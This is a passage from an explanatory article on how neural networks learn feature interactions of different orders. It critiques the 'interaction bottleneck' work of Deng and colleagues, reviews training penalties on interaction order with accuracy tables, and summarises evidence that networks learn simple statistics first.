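|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 0 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Majority vote of x₁, x₂ and x₃ | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

With a context of m variables, the measurement can detect interactions among at most m + 2 variables. A large context reveals interactions of every order, including pairs, so a network can score highly on "high-order" interactions in this sense while computing only products of two features.

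In trained networks, Deng and colleagues found strong interactions when the context contained less than 10% or more than 90% of the variables, and weak ones around 50%. They call this U-shaped pattern the representation bottleneck. In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (December 2025), Deng, Ren and colleagues reported the same pattern in vision transformers, text transformers such as BERT, and networks that classify three-dimensional shapes. They conclude that networks have difficulty learning interactions of intermediate complexity.

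The majority vote shows why that conclusion doesn't apply to interaction order. Features 1 and 2 reinforce each other when feature 3 is absent, because both must vote yes, and are redundant when it is present, because either one is enough. Half of the medium-sized contexts include feature 3, so the two effects cancel there. This produces a perfect U even though the function has no interaction above order 3.

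Deng and colleagues attribute the pattern to a similar cancellation in the gradients. With 12 variables there is one possible context of size 0, one of size 10, and 252 of size 5. If the gradients for different contexts are independent and average to zero, they largely cancel for medium contexts. The formula then gives a learning signal for medium contexts that is 3% of the signal for empty ones, compared with 9% for full contexts. Independence is a strong assumption, since two contexts that share most of their variables probably give similar gradients. With 100 variables the formula predicts a dip of more than 14 orders of magnitude. Deng and colleagues match the measured curves by using a smaller number of variables than the input contains, arguing that networks' internal features are redundant, so the agreement supports the theory less than it appears to.

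### Training for a chosen order

The 2021 paper also adds a term to the training loss that compares the network's outputs on two copies of an input, one with more variables masked than the other. The difference between the outputs mainly reflects interactions whose context size falls between the numbers of unmasked variables in the two copies. One version of the term rewards correct classification from this difference, which strengthens those interactions, and the other rewards uncertainty, which weakens them.

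Deng and colleagues trained "low-order" networks by penalising contexts with 70% to 100% of the variables, "middle-order" networks by encouraging those with 30% to 70%, and "high-order" networks by penalising those with 0% to 50%. The table shows the test accuracy of three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on 50 of the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10, AlexNet | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | Tiny ImageNet, AlexNet | Tiny ImageNet, VGG-16 | Tiny ImageNet, VGG-19 |
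|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 88.5% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 56.0% | 56.2% | 52.6% |
| Low-order | 87.0% | 90.0% | 89.7% | 58.7% | 55.6% | 55.0% |
| Middle-order | 86.7% | 90.3% | 90.0% | 53.9% | 55.8% | 53.4% |
| High-order | 88.7% | 90.8% | 90.8% | 56.1% | 55.4% | 53.3% |

The low-order networks lose 0.5 to 1.6 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and gain more than two points in two of the three comparisons on Tiny ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet has 50 test images per class, which gives a standard error of about one point, so the gains there are suggestive at best.

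The 2025 paper reports the training loss and the gap between training and test loss for AlexNet and VGG-16. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the low-order network had a higher training loss than the normally trained network (0.093 against 0.004) but a smaller gap (0.384 against 0.580). Adding the two gives a test loss of 0.477 for the low-order network and 0.584 for the normal one. In all four comparisons, the low-order networks have the lowest test loss and the high-order networks the highest. Deng and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which low-order interactions generalise better and high-order ones fit better.

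Changes in interaction order may not fully explain the lower test loss. One of the two copies in the low-order penalty is the complete input, so the penalty directly discourages confident predictions. Less overconfidence would lower the test loss even if the interactions stayed the same, and would be consistent with the slightly lower accuracy on CIFAR-10.

For a table of census records and one of television commercials, the 2021 paper lists accuracy only on inputs altered to fool the network. On the census data, a five-layer network classified 42% of the altered inputs correctly with low-order training, 38% with normal training and 7% with high-order training. On the commercials, the figures were 30%, 27% and 22%. This accuracy measures robustness and is weak evidence of how many interactions the task needs. On ordinary test data, the 2025 paper describes the final accuracies of the variants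 as "surprisingly close", although the high-order networks fitted the training data almost perfectly and overfitted badly.

The low-order penalty is much less restrictive than its name suggests. In an image of 100 patches, it doesn't penalize interactions among up to about 70 patches, and it never limits how pixels combine within a patch. On CIFAR-10, a network loses at most 1.6 points of accuracy when training discourages interactions that depend on nearly the whole image. These results don't establish whether interactions among only two or three patches would be enough.

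Unlike a hard cap, a penalty also lets the network keep a discouraged interaction whenever that interaction lowers the classification loss by more than it raises the penalty. Photographs contain redundant evidence as well, so a network that loses one kind of cue may rely on another. The low-order networks' accuracy therefore doesn't prove that global structure is unimportant, just as the high-order networks' accuracy, which held up under a penalty on interactions in small contexts, doesn't prove that local detail is useless for recognising objects. When Deng and colleagues masked parts of the images, the high-order networks depended more on the overall arrangement of an object and the low-order networks more on scattered local patches.

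### Simple statistics first

Ordinary training also favours simple structure early on, even without a penalty. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, 2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on three imitations of the dataset, starting from the same initial weights each time. They tested every network on the real CIFAR-10 photographs.

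| Training images | What they share with the photographs | Steps during which test accuracy matched |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from one normal distribution per class | Means and covariances | about 50 |
| Images from a generative adversarial network per class | Means, covariances and some higher-order statistics | about 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model | Closer match in higher-order statistics | about 2,000 |

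At their batch size of 128, 50 steps cover about an eighth of one pass through the data. During that time the network learned only from each class's average image and the covariances between pixels. The other networks they tested, including a vision transformer and a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, also learned from simple statistics first.

The order of the statistics a network learns from can differ from the interaction order of the function it computes. Refinetti and colleagues show this with a single artificial neuron, which applies a fixed curve to one weighted sum of its inputs. The neuron first aligned its weights with the difference between the two class averages, then corrected for the covariances, and finally used fourth-order statistics, which improved its accuracy further. Its decision boundary remained a straight line throughout, and its interaction order stayed at 1.

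The reverse can also happen. Suppose two equally common classes have jointly normal features with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is +0.8 in one class and −0.8 in the other. The classes differ only in a second-order statistic, but the log-odds are about 4.4x₁x₂, which no GAM can represent.

The average output of a polynomial of degree D depends only on the statistics of its inputs up to order D. A quadratic model therefore has the same average output on a class of photographs and on its Gaussian imitation, so a network whose average output differs between them must use terms above degree 2. A network whose averages match may still use such terms, since their effects can cancel.

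*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tests networks throughout training on synthetic data that match the real data in low-order statistics and are otherwise as random as possible. The networks did well on these data early in training but lost this ability later. The paper also edits examples from one class so that their low-order statistics match another's, and checks whether networks then assign them to the second class.

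The paper extends the idea to text, where the frequencies of short word sequences serve as the low-order statistics. If each word is a vector of zeros with a single 1, the average product of two neighbouring vectors is the table of word-pair frequencies. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks change during training, cites evidence that early in training, language models form a small subnetwork that predicts from the previous token. This fits the early resemblance to n-gram statistics that Nguyen found.

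These results fit the staircase theorems, in which networks learn high-order products through lower-order ones. They can also be consistent with the interaction bottleneck. Deng and colleagues found strong interactions in large contexts by the tenth pass through the data, but a plain pairwise effect also scores highly in large contexts.

It is less certain that the preference for simple structure comes from the networks themselves. *Position* suggests that networks may simply learn frequent patterns first, and that these patterns are easy to describe with low-order statistics because of nature or the way people collect data. If so, the same networks would learn in a different sequence on data whose frequent patterns were high-order.

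The amount of data has a similar effect to the length of training. Refinetti and colleagues found that, when they trained their single neuron on a small, fixed number of examples, the real data and the Gaussian imitation gave the same test accuracy. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) explain this kind of transition, from simple features to complex ones, as a trade-off between how long it takes to describe the model and how long it takes to describe the data given the model. A complex feature lengthens the first description, so it is worth using only when there are enough examples for its better fit to shorten the second by more. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks switched from simple features to complex ones in the sequence the theory predicts.
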